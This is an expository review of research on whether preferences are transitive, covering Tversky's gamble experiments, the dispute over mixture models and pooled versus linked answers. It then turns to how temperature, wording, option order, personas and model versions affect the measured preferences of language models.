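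In a 2008 experiment, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested how independent one person's errors are of each other. They asked people eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess to each. Some people gave the second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and a 2014 replication found the same. But adding a second guess made immediately improved accuracy only about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess. After three weeks, it improved accuracy about a third as much.

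A little algebra shows why it matters whose guesses they are. Suppose that each guess has an average squared error of σ², and that the errors of any two guesses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N guesses then has an expected squared error of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If errors are unrelated, averaging two guesses halves the squared error, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a hundredth. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.5, averaging two guesses reduces it by only a quarter, and no number of guesses can reduce it by more than half. So if one person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 and different people's errors are unrelated, the average of a thousand guesses from one person is slightly worse than the average of one guess each from two people. Real guesses seem to come close to this. In three large guessing contests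 outside the laboratory, the average of many guesses by one person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

Vul and Pashler measured accuracy, but averaging a person's answers can make them more accurate without making them more coherent. When Nilsson and colleagues had participants judge the same probabilities twice, the averages of each person's two judgments contained more conjunction fallacies than the separate judgments did.

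Costello and Watts think the cause is rounding. Participants answered in steps of 10 points, so they often gave the same number for an event and for its combination with another. Such a tie does not count as a fallacy. Averaging two answers allows values in steps of 5, which breaks some of the ties and turns some of those into fallacies. When they simulated the experiment with their memory model and rounded answers, the fallacy rate rose from 16% in the separate judgments to 19% in the averages.

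More repetition would eventually lower the rate for most pairs of events, but not for all. If every frosty day a person remembers was also cloudy, "frosty" and "frosty and cloudy" have the same true probability. In the model, her average estimates will be in the wrong order about half the time, however many judgments she averages, although the gap between them will shrink.

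## Telling whether inconsistency lies in the person or in the pooling

Suppose a researcher knows only that two thirds of answers favour x over y, two thirds favour y over z, and two thirds favour z over x. These figures could come from Condorcet's voters, from the adviser who ranks meeting places by their distance from that day's classroom, or from a population in which everybody's preferences are circular, with two thirds of its members preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and the other third preferring the reverse. No test of the figures alone can distinguish these cases.

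Linked answers can show whether inconsistency lies in the person or in the pooling, because the researcher knows which answers came from the same respondent. The table shows the expected results for 27 sets of answers in each case, where a set is one answer to each of the three questions.

| Answers in the set fit | Fixed voters | A new ranking for each question | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
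| xyz | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| yzx | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| zxy | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| xzy, yxz or zyx | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| the circle x over y, y over z, z over x | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| the opposite circle | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Voters with fixed rankings never give a circular set of answers. The middle column describes the adviser if her student asks each question on a different, randomly chosen day. The chance that she picks x over y, y over z and z over x is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, and the chance of the opposite circle is 1/27. A third of her sets are therefore circular, even though she has an ordinary ranking every day. If the student asked all three questions on the same day, the adviser's answers would match the first column. Linking a respondent's answers helps show whether the inconsistency lies in the person or in the pooling only if the respondent's ranking stays the same from one question to the next.

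In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) used this argument to criticise Regenwetter and colleagues. He invented two datasets, each with 100 repetitions of three questions. The choice shares for the three pairs were almost identical (0.66, 0.67 and 0.33 in one, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34 in the other), and both datasets satisfied the mixture condition. But every set of answers was transitive in the first dataset and circular in the second. He concluded that researchers should analyse whole sets of answers.

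Linked answers can also be checked against a limit on how often a circle appears, which pair shares cannot. If a respondent draws a new ranking for each question, the probabilities of the three choices in a circle add up to at most 2. Their product is largest when each is two thirds, so a given circle can appear in at most 8/27 of the sets, or about 30%. In another of Birnbaum's invented examples, 71 of 200 sets (35.5%) show the same circle, although the pair shares easily pass the mixture condition (0.795 + 0.600 − 0.595 = 0.80). Independent answers with those shares would produce about 55 such sets. The best-fitting explanation was that the respondent held the circular preference in two thirds of the sets and a ranking in the rest, and made errors in about a fifth of the answers.

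### What each design can show

In a between-subject design, different people answer different questions, so the researcher learns what share of people prefer each option in a pair, but not how any one person would answer all the questions. Such data can prove that some people have circular preferences only if the shares violate the mixture condition. For example, if 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, the shares add up to 2.1. Anyone who ranks the options can hold at most two of these preferences, so at least 10% of people must hold all three, which is circular. If all three shares are two thirds, anywhere from none to all of the people could have circular preferences.

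In a within-subject design, each person answers every question, so the researcher can count the circular sets of answers. But with only one set per person, the researcher can't tell whether a circular set reflects a preference or a slip.

Repeating the questions helps, because people who slip will sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. If someone slips with probability e each time, and the slips are independent, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Birnbaum applies this to a choice between two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. One pays $95 or $12 and the other pays $84 or $10, so the first is better in every way. If 18% of repeated answers differ, the slip rate is 10%. If 10% of choices also go to the worse gamble, slips alone can explain those choices, even if nobody prefers the worse gamble.

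However, pooling one person's repeated answers can produce a Condorcet circle, as it did for the adviser.

### Tversky's experiment and the dispute over it

Tversky chose his five gambles to encourage circular choices, in which a person prefers each gamble to the next safer one but prefers the safest to the riskiest. After Regenwetter and colleagues converted the prizes to 2007 prices, the riskiest gamble gave 7 chances in 24 of winning $28.00, and the safest gave 11 chances in 24 of winning $22.40. Each step from the riskiest to the safest lowered the prize by $1.40 and added one chance in 24. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles might ignore the small difference in the odds and take the bigger prize, but the same person might notice the odds when comparing the riskiest with the safest, and take the safest.

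Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each made 400 choices over five weekly sessions, half of them between unrelated options. He found cycles within individual students' majority choices and concluded that individuals can be intransitive.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's results with a more suitable statistical test, and only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. By their conservative count, 110 studies published after 1985 still reported that Tversky had shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

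Regenwetter and colleagues thought weak stochastic transitivity was the wrong rule, so they tested Tversky's data against the mixture condition instead. Two of the eight students satisfied it exactly. The other six violated it, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain, even though Tversky had picked all eight because they seemed prone to intransitive choices.

They then ran a new experiment with 18 students and no screening. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, adjusted to 2007 prices. The second had cash prizes with equal expected values, which made the choices harder, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. The experimenters mixed these choices with about 200 unrelated ones, so that each pair reappeared only after 24 or more trials, and paid out on one randomly chosen decision.

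Of the 54 tests (18 students with three sets each), two showed a significant violation of the mixture condition. Chance alone would produce two or three at the 5% level. But both violations came from the same student, in the two sets with cash prizes, and each had a p-value below 0.01. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, and the student may well have had circular preferences.

The test detects large violations fairly well. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents with choice probabilities drawn at random from those that violate the mixture condition, and the test rejected the condition for 76.6% of them. But it cannot detect circular preferences whose average satisfies the condition, like those in the last column of the table, no matter how often the researcher repeats the questions. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of circular preferences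 might also explain their data, but they prefer the transitive explanation because it is simpler and allows far fewer patterns.

### Why counting circles is not enough

Regenwetter and colleagues counted circular sets, which might seem enough to settle the matter. They treated each student's first answers to all the pairs as one round, the second answers as another, and so on up to 20. Five gambles contain ten groups of three, so each student gave 200 triples of answers for each set of gambles.

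The student who violated the mixture condition had 29 circular triples in one cash set and 46 in the other. Twelve of the data sets that did not violate the condition had more than 29, and one had 55. A student who tosses a coin for every choice satisfies the condition, because all her choice probabilities are 0.5, but she will produce about 50 circular triples out of 200. A high count may therefore mean only that a student hardly cares which gamble she gets.

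The same problem affects research that sorts people into consistent and inconsistent groups. In 2010 Kalenscher and colleagues studied the brain activity that accompanies intransitive preferences, and identified the people who had them with an index they had devised. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the index was not based on any model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants using established tests.

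### Do people answer independently?

The statistical test of the mixture condition treats a person's 20 answers to a question as independent draws with a constant probability, an assumption Birnbaum doubts. He found that for 15 of the 18 students in the 2011 experiment, sets of answers given further apart in the session tended to be less alike. If nothing had changed during the session, he would have expected this of about nine students. In his own research with Bahra, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for two or more blocks of trials and later followed the exact opposite ranking for two or more. Someone who spent half the experiment on each ranking would have choice probabilities of 0.5 on every question, the same as a coin-tosser's, yet none of her blocks would contain a circle.

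Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, defended the assumption against two new statistical tests that Birnbaum had developed from his criticism. They argued that the tests' false-positive rate was unknown, and showed that the results did not hold up in the two thirds of the data that Birnbaum had left out. They also applied an existing test based on how often a person switches answers between successive presentations of a question. It rejected independence in 17 of 540 cases (about 3%), fewer than the 5% expected by chance. However, each case had only 20 answers, so the test could easily miss a gradual change.

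A change in a student's ranking does not by itself break the mixture condition, because if the student's choice probabilities satisfy the condition at every moment, their average does too. But a change can hide circular preferences that appear in only one part of the session. Cha and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis allowing for a warm-up period at the start, and the mixture model fitted equally well.

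One student in the 2011 experiment shows what linked answers can add. Birnbaum points out that this student, in the set based on Tversky's gambles, chose the $25.20 gamble over the $23.80 one in 80% of trials, $26.60 over $25.20 in 85%, and $28.00 over $26.60 in 90%, but also chose $23.80 over $28.00 in 80%, which completes the circle that Tversky predicted. A ranking can agree with at most three of these four preferences, so under the mixture condition the four probabilities can add up to at most 3. Here they add up to 3.35, but with 20 trials per pair the violation was not significant (p = 0.09).

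The linked answers are stronger evidence. All four choices that form the circle occurred together in 12 of the student's 20 sets. Independent choices from a mixture of rankings would produce the full circle at most 32% of the time, so the chance of seeing it 12 or more times is at most 0.008. Birnbaum still would not call the result conclusive, because there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, and so more opportunities for a circle to appear by chance.

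### How much people differ from one another

Birnbaum's case against treating repeated answers as independent is strongest for groups. In his 2007 experiment with Gutierrez, 327 people chose between gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger, and answered each question twice. For one pair of gambles, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. If people's second answers had been unrelated to their first, about 146 would have switched.

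The results fit a model in which people have stable preferences that differ between individuals, and make errors 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the question. The error rate is estimated from how often people changed their answer when asked the same question again, so the model does not have to assume that anyone's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of people had truly circular preferences on the three gambles they analysed with this model. Of the 183 people who gave the most consistent answers, 141 followed the same ranking and 17 followed its reverse.

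The 107 pooled data sets that Regenwetter and colleagues previously reanalyzed included these results. Pooled shares could show only that some mixture of rankings was possible, while the repeated and linked answers show who held which ranking.

A person's preferences can also vary systematically within an experiment. Tsai and Böckenholt (2008), in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, studied choices between rewards at different times, such as a smaller amount soon or a larger one later. Most models treat inconsistent choices as independent random errors. Tsai and Böckenholt's model includes this as a special case, but it also lets an option's value change systematically from one comparison to another, and it estimates differences between people separately. They report that it captures both systematic violations of transitivity and differences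 in taste. A model that assumed all errors were random would treat the systematic violations within each person as noise.

Their conclusion is not directly comparable with that of Regenwetter and colleagues, who found no significant violation of the mixture condition among five people in an earlier experiment by the same two researchers. An option whose value changes with the comparison can produce circular choices, but it can also produce choice probabilities that match some mixture of rankings. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* also reports that such choices vary between people and within one person over short periods.

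Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, trace many of the conflicting results to the way researchers model variation in choices. Earlier work had asked only whether people are transitive. They ask in what way and how robustly each person is transitive, and find that people differ. One person may have a single ranking and slip occasionally, while another moves between several rankings and never slips, so applying one test to everyone in a crowd may wrongly classify some of them as inconsistent. The adviser with choice probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, for example, breaks the mixture condition, which doesn't allow for slips. But he may have one fixed ranking and slip on 10% of choices between neighbours and 30% of choices between the first and the last.

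### Who still thinks that people have circular preferences

Birnbaum and Regenwetter disagree about method, but they agree that the evidence for Tversky's claim of intransitive preferences is weak. Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's students did have such preferences, perhaps because the probability wheels for neighbouring gambles looked identical to them. *Risky decision making*, a later study of this idea, also describes the older evidence as indecisive, since transitive preferences could explain it.

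Other researchers still defend the idea that people have circular preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a reanalysis of six replications of Tversky's task. It uses a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, so that preferences can be transitive or circular depending on how much weight each difference gets. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. A person who switches between rankings can also violate it, so the violations alone do not rule out transitive preferences. But switching could produce circles in any direction, so the model's correct prediction of the pattern is some evidence for circular preferences.

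In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries based on a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B five times in nine, B pays more than C five times in nine, and C pays more than A five times in nine. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose A over B, B over C and C over A without making any mistakes. Butler and Pogrebna found that such circles could be the most common pattern of choices with lotteries of this type. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his model of true preferences and slips. In reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* accepts his model as a coherent way to test transitivity, but notes that other researchers dispute whether it is uniquely suited to this.

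*Identifying nontransitive preferences* uses response times to avoid assuming a particular model of noise. Response times can reveal a preference when the choices alone are too noisy. In two existing data sets of repeated choices, the paper reports some circular patterns that no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices can explain.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people have circular preferences and for which options. Circles in majority choices or pooled data still do not prove that individuals are inconsistent.

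### What this requires of data from a language model

A researcher who puts each question to a language model in a separate conversation, or who reads the probabilities directly as Wasson and colleagues did, gets no linked answers. The researcher can group one answer to each of the three questions into a set, but those answers are no more closely connected than any other three. The share of circular sets can therefore be calculated from the choice probabilities by multiplication. If a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x with probability two thirds each, a third of its sets will be circular, as in the middle column of the table. Counting circular sets in thousands of samples would add no information beyond the pair probabilities.

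This can make a comparison with people unfair. Suppose a researcher finds that 5% of people choose in a circle, and that a third of the sets assembled from a model's separate samples are circular. Each person answered all three questions with much the same tastes, while each of the model's sets combines three unrelated samples. If the researcher assembled the human sets the same way, from three different people's answers, a third of the sets from Condorcet's perfectly consistent voters would also be circular.

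Asking all the questions in one conversation links the answers, but the model then computes each new answer from the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers. If the transcript already shows a choice of x over y and of y over z, the model may choose x over z just by continuing the pattern. Consistent answers would then show that the model can complete a ranking, but would be only weak evidence of what it would have chosen if asked each question in a separate conversation. An odd first answer can also carry over into the later ones.

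Experimenters have a similar difficulty with people, who may remember what they chose. Tversky spread his questions over five weeks and mixed in unrelated ones. Unrelated questions are less useful with a language model, because earlier answers remain in the transcript word for word unless the conversation becomes too long for the model to process. Asking the model for a complete ranking does not solve the problem either, because a ranking cannot be circular.

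One way around this is to link the answers through a shared opening, such as a persona. The researcher writes the opening and starts a separate copy of the conversation from it for each question, so no copy contains an answer to another question. Repeating each question many times gives choice probabilities for that opening, which the researcher can test for transitivity before averaging over different openings. Each opening then takes the place of one person who answers repeatedly. This fails if the opening has little effect on the model's choices, because the copies are then no more linked than ordinary separate conversations.

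The researcher can also measure the effect of earlier answers by asking a question both in a fresh conversation and after the other questions, with their order varied. If the choice probabilities differ, the consistency of the long conversation comes at least partly from the transcript.

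## What varies when a language model is sampled

A language model's answer to a question can change with the random draw, the wording, the order of the options, the persona, the version of the model and earlier answers in the same conversation. Researchers often average over several of these at once, which makes it hard to say whether the result describes one respondent asked repeatedly, one respondent asked in different ways, or several respondents.

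### Asking the same question again

The random seed affects only which token is drawn, while temperature changes the probabilities it is drawn from. Suppose a model that answers with a single token chooses x over y with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the probability of x to 0.69. At a temperature of 0.2 the probability is 0.88, and at 0 the model always chooses x.

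The temperature can therefore decide whether a model passes a test of transitivity. Suppose the same model also chooses y over z with probability 0.6 and x over z with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the sum is 0.8 and the model satisfies the mixture condition. At 0.2, the sum is 1.65 and it fails. At 0, it always chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. A temperature of 0 works like a majority vote among the model's possible answers to each question, so it can produce a circle as Condorcet's voters do. The result for weak stochastic transitivity is the same at every temperature, because temperature doesn't change which answer is more likely.

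The nearest human counterpart to resampling a model is asking the same person the same questions again. Psychologists retest people to find out whether a trait lasts, and the answers may differ because of mood or fatigue. Lin points out in the workflow paper that a model without memory of other conversations has no such changes, so rerunning a prompt measures only how widely its answers spread. This is cleaner than retesting a person in one respect, because the model can't remember its earlier answers and repeat them.

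A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers that process many requests in parallel can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a company may update a model between two requests.

### Changing the wording or the options

Rewording a prompt changes the input, so the model computes new probabilities. The closest equivalent for people is reframing a question, or using a second version of a questionnaire meant to measure the same thing.

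Framing affects people too, but language models also respond to changes that most people would hardly notice. Lin's review describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which models judged moral dilemmas. Relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of their preferences, so the moral view a researcher reports might depend on the labels. Framing effects are easier to measure in a model than in a person, though, because a model can be given each version of a question in a fresh conversation, whereas someone who has read one version may recognise the next.

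Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) measured the effects of seed and wording separately in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as national pride, trust and abortion. To test wording, they wrote the accompanying instructions in 30 ways, varying the tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and the description of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". To test seed, they ran one version with ten seeds.

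For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, meaning the model's own variation was larger than the typical difference between models. The method tends to produce high ratios because it adds standard deviations, which gives a larger total than combining variances, as Nguyen and Ahmad had intended to do. GPT-4o also ran at its default temperature, so its answers to different wordings already included some sampling noise.

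Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers across seeds because Nguyen and Ahmad could run it only with deterministic settings. But when they asked it how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, 25 of 29 rewordings produced a different answer from the first version. The standard deviation was 1.23 points, so most of the shifts were small. Still, a researcher who had only rerun the first prompt would have wrongly thought that the model had one fixed view.

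The order of the options can make the same model look coherent or incoherent. Suppose a model has no preferences and always picks whichever option comes first. If the researcher presents the pairs as "x or y", "y or z" and "x or z", the answers fit the ranking xyz. If the last pair is "z or x", the answers form a circle. If the researcher presents every pair in both orders and averages the results, all the choice probabilities are 0.5 and the model passes both tests of transitivity.

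People may also favour the first option, so survey researchers often randomise the order. Averaging over both orders works for a model only if the bias is equally strong whichever option comes first. It also gives the same choice probability, 0.6, to a model that picks x 60% of the time in either order and to one that picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second.

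### Answering as somebody else

A persona also changes the input, but the researcher wants the result to resemble a different person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested how closely it does. They selected 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries, and wrote a persona for each from that person's characteristics and values. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer 15 questions as each persona, and compared the answers with the real respondents'.

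The characteristics in the personas explained 19% of the variance in real people's answers. The same personas produced variance equal to 62% of the human total in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Two people with the same profile often disagree, but a model tends to give the answer typical of the profile.

The profile leaves 81% of human variance unexplained, partly because people who share a profile have different opinions and partly because the same person might answer differently on another day. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12% as much variation as this unexplained part, so ten samples from a persona vary much less than ten people who fit its description. Because each person answered only once, the study can't measure how much of the unexplained variance comes from people's own inconsistency, which is the part that repeated samples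 most resemble.

Personas can also have too little influence. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) examined features of models' language when they wrote as different personas, with three samples for each. Differences between personas accounted for about 50% of the variation in Qwen3-4B and 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her. In MiniMax-M2-Her, two texts by the same persona differed almost as much as texts by different personas. Researchers could not rely on personas here to link a model's answers as if each persona were a person. Free text gives a model far more ways to vary than a survey question with a few options, which may explain why this result differs so much from that of Suchecki and Florès.

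### Conversation history and model version

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested how a model's ratings change when its earlier answers are in view. They asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one after another with their earlier ratings in view, and all together in one list.

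Marks and Vollberg fitted power curves relating the rating to the amount. For separate prompts the exponent was between 0.16 and 0.20, so a sum ten times larger made the rating only about one and a half times larger. The exponent rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models could see their earlier ratings, and to between 0.87 and 0.98 for the full list, where a tenfold increase in the sum made the rating seven to ten times larger. The list also changed the answer format, which may explain some of the increase, but the exponent also rose in the sequential ratings, which kept the original format.

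People also judge amounts differently when they can compare them, so a model's conversation history is comparable to human memory. The comparison is weaker when researchers treat each conversation as a separate participant. Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants for each model and condition, using the same model for all 30 and varying only the random draws and a number that fixed details such as the order of the questions. When the simulated participants could see their earlier ratings, they diverged. Some gave ratings that rose steadily with the amount, while others gave similar high ratings to almost any gain. These differences could only arise during the experiment, whereas 30 people would already have different tastes when it began.

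Updating a model changes the network, so the same prompt and seed may give different probabilities. This is more like replacing a respondent than retesting one, though the updated model may keep the same name. Lin cites research that found large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between March and June 2023. In another study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, across two versions.

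An old version of a model may also become unavailable. Marks and Vollberg could not repeat their test of Llama 3.1 405B because the provider had withdrawn it. They reached all their models through a service that may send the same request to different copies of a model and does not report the temperature it used. A researcher who interviews people again after a year can check that they are the same people, which may not be possible with a model reached this way.

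### Dividing up the variation

To find out how much of the variation comes from wording, a researcher needs several samples from each of several wordings. The variance of all the answers then has two parts:

total variance = variance between the wordings' averages + average variance within a wording

Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings of a choice between x and y, counting x as 1 and y as 0. The model chooses x 87% of the time with five of the wordings and 33% of the time with the other five, so the overall share is 60%. Each wording's average is 0.27 above or below 0.6, so the variance between wordings is 0.27² ≈ 0.073. The variance within a wording is 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.113 for the first five and 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.221 for the others, or 0.167 on average. The total variance is 0.24, and wording accounts for about 30% of it.

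With only one sample per wording, the researcher could not separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. The measured variation across wordings would include both, as it did for GPT-4o.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger analysis of this kind. The researchers asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and sampling each model 100 times per prompt, for 12,000 answers in all. They used an automatic system to score the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and counted the ideas in each answer.

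| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Differences between prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Prompts that affect some models more than others | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Same model, same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The last row shows what the random draw contributes when nothing else changes, although it may also include effects such as server load. That contribution is three times as large for the number of ideas as for originality, so a single answer is a better guide to how original a model's ideas are than to how many it usually offers. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to choices between gambles, because they come from one task that invites variety.

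They also depend on which prompts the researchers included. Some of the ten made minor changes to a basic prompt, such as spelling errors or a different order of information, with little effect on originality. Others were meant to improve the answers, for instance by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. If Haase and colleagues had used only paraphrases, the share due to prompts would presumably have been much smaller.

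The effect of a prompt also varied between models. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the creative persona but came as low as eleventh with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. A comparison based on one prompt could have ranked Grok first or eleventh.

### What a thousand samples are worth

Samples from the same wording tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of samples from different wordings. The effective sample size measures how much less:

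effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of samples, m is the number of samples per wording, and r is the correlation between samples that share a wording. The value of r is also the share of the variance that lies between wordings. If r is 0, wording makes no difference and the effective sample size is n. If r is 1, the model always gives the same answer to a given wording, and the effective sample size is the number of wordings.

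Suppose a researcher draws 100 samples from each of ten wordings, and r is 0.3 as in the example above. The effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 30.7, or about 33. If the model chooses x 60% of the time, the margin of error is 3 percentage points when all 1,000 answers are treated as independent. With an effective sample size of 33, it is about 17 points, so the researcher could no longer be confident that the model prefers x across reasonable wordings. Weak stochastic transitivity depends on that preference.

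Drawing more samples from the same ten wordings would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of wordings divided by r, which is 10 / 0.3, or about 33. One sample from each of 100 wordings would give an effective sample size of 100.

The study by Haase and colleagues has the same design as this example, with 1,000 answers per model spread over ten prompts. Setting aside differences between models, the prompts account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% of that in the number of ideas. The 1,000 answers from a typical model are therefore equivalent to about 12 independent observations of originality and 32 of the number of ideas.

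The same formula applies when a researcher repeats a set of questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that pairs of repeated estimates from Google's Gemma 4 26B had a correlation of 0.865, so two estimates gave as much information as 1.07 independent estimates. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was 1 and the second estimate added no information.

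These corrections apply when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about wordings in general. If the question is only how the model responds to those ten wordings, the 1,000 samples give a precise answer. The formula assumes that the ten were picked independently from all reasonable wordings. Ten paraphrases by the same author may share a feature that affects the model, in which case even 33 is too high.

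Averaging over more questions, wordings and samples reduces random variation. It does not remove the effect of choosing one temperature or one model, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains. To measure that effect, researchers have to repeat the study with other temperatures and models. The 33 observations in the example all come from a single model.

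### An individual or a population?

When Sühr and colleagues tried treating language models first as individuals and then as populations in 2023, both approaches gave discouraging results.

One measure of individual coherence is whether a respondent agrees with both a statement and its opposite, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". A respondent who answers consistently scores 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which made it more inconsistent than 89% of the human sample but still within the human range. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which hardly any human matched.

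For the population view, they checked whether the models' answers reflected the five personality traits that the questionnaire measures in people. None of the models' answers did, with or without personas. These results suggest that a questionnaire designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model, whichever view a researcher takes.

Lin's review, published in the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, rejects both views as defaults. Lin cites a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues as evidence that samples do not behave like a population of independent members. The study's simulated participants reproduced human behaviour in bargaining games and in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. They did not reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the accuracy gained by averaging many people's guesses, because their errors were not independent.

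Researchers can still use repeated samples to estimate a model's choice probabilities. They have to choose between the two views only when they compare the estimate with human data, because a human choice probability describes either one person or a group.

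## Testing a model's preferences with and without averaging

Researchers often ask a language model each question with the options in both orders and average the results. This averaging can determine whether the model's preferences look coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, averaged first and concluded that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models grow. Wasson and colleagues ran the same tests before and after averaging and often got different results.

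### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They collected ten answers, then swapped the options and collected ten more. They used the share of the 20 answers that favoured an outcome as its choice probability.

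The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers asked about 8,965. They started with random pairs and made a rough estimate of each outcome's utility. Then they kept adding pairs that looked nearly tied, or whose outcomes had few comparisons, and updating the estimates.

Their utility scale is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone. Each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ. Whenever a question comes up, the utility of each option is drawn afresh from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the option with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then

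P(xy) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below t. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0, and noise of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The model chooses x over y with probability Φ(0.6), or about 0.73, y over z with probability 0.66 and x over z with probability 0.88. Mazeika and colleagues worked backwards from the observed probabilities to the 1,000 numbers (an average and a noise level for each outcome) that best reproduced them.

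Data that perfectly fit this scale pass both tests of transitivity. In each pair, the outcome with the higher average is chosen more than half the time, so the majority choices follow the order of the averages. Each round of draws also ranks the outcomes, so the choice probabilities come from a mixture of rankings.

Real data do not fit the scale perfectly, so the researchers measured how well it predicted choices between pairs left out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher average utility. Like weak stochastic transitivity, this test considers only whether each choice probability is above or below one half. Choice probabilities like the second adviser's (0.9, 0.9 and 0.7) could therefore score 100% and still violate the mixture condition.

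The scale predicted 92.0% of the left-out choices for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent who answered at random. About 2.5% of the triples sampled from GPT-4o's choices were circular. Across the 23 models in the study, accuracy rose with MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76), and circular choices became rarer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the researchers used as a proxy for model scale.

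Larger models were also more decisive, which explains some of this trend. Suppose a small model has a perfectly consistent ranking but prefers x to y only 55% of the time. In 20 answers, y will win a majority about a quarter of the time and tie with x another 16% of the time. These accidental majorities contradict the ranking. A large model with the same ranking and a 95% preference would almost never produce one. Both models satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the small one would look less coherent.

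### Which steps pool the answers

Pooling the ten answers to an identical prompt only reduces sampling noise, because all ten estimate the same choice probability. Combining the two orders, however, may give a probability that does not describe the model's answers in either order.

Fitting the scale also smooths over inconsistencies. If a kayak wins some comparisons it should lose and loses some it should win, the fit can assign it more noise, which makes those results less surprising. The contradictory choices then appear as variation in how much the model likes kayaks.

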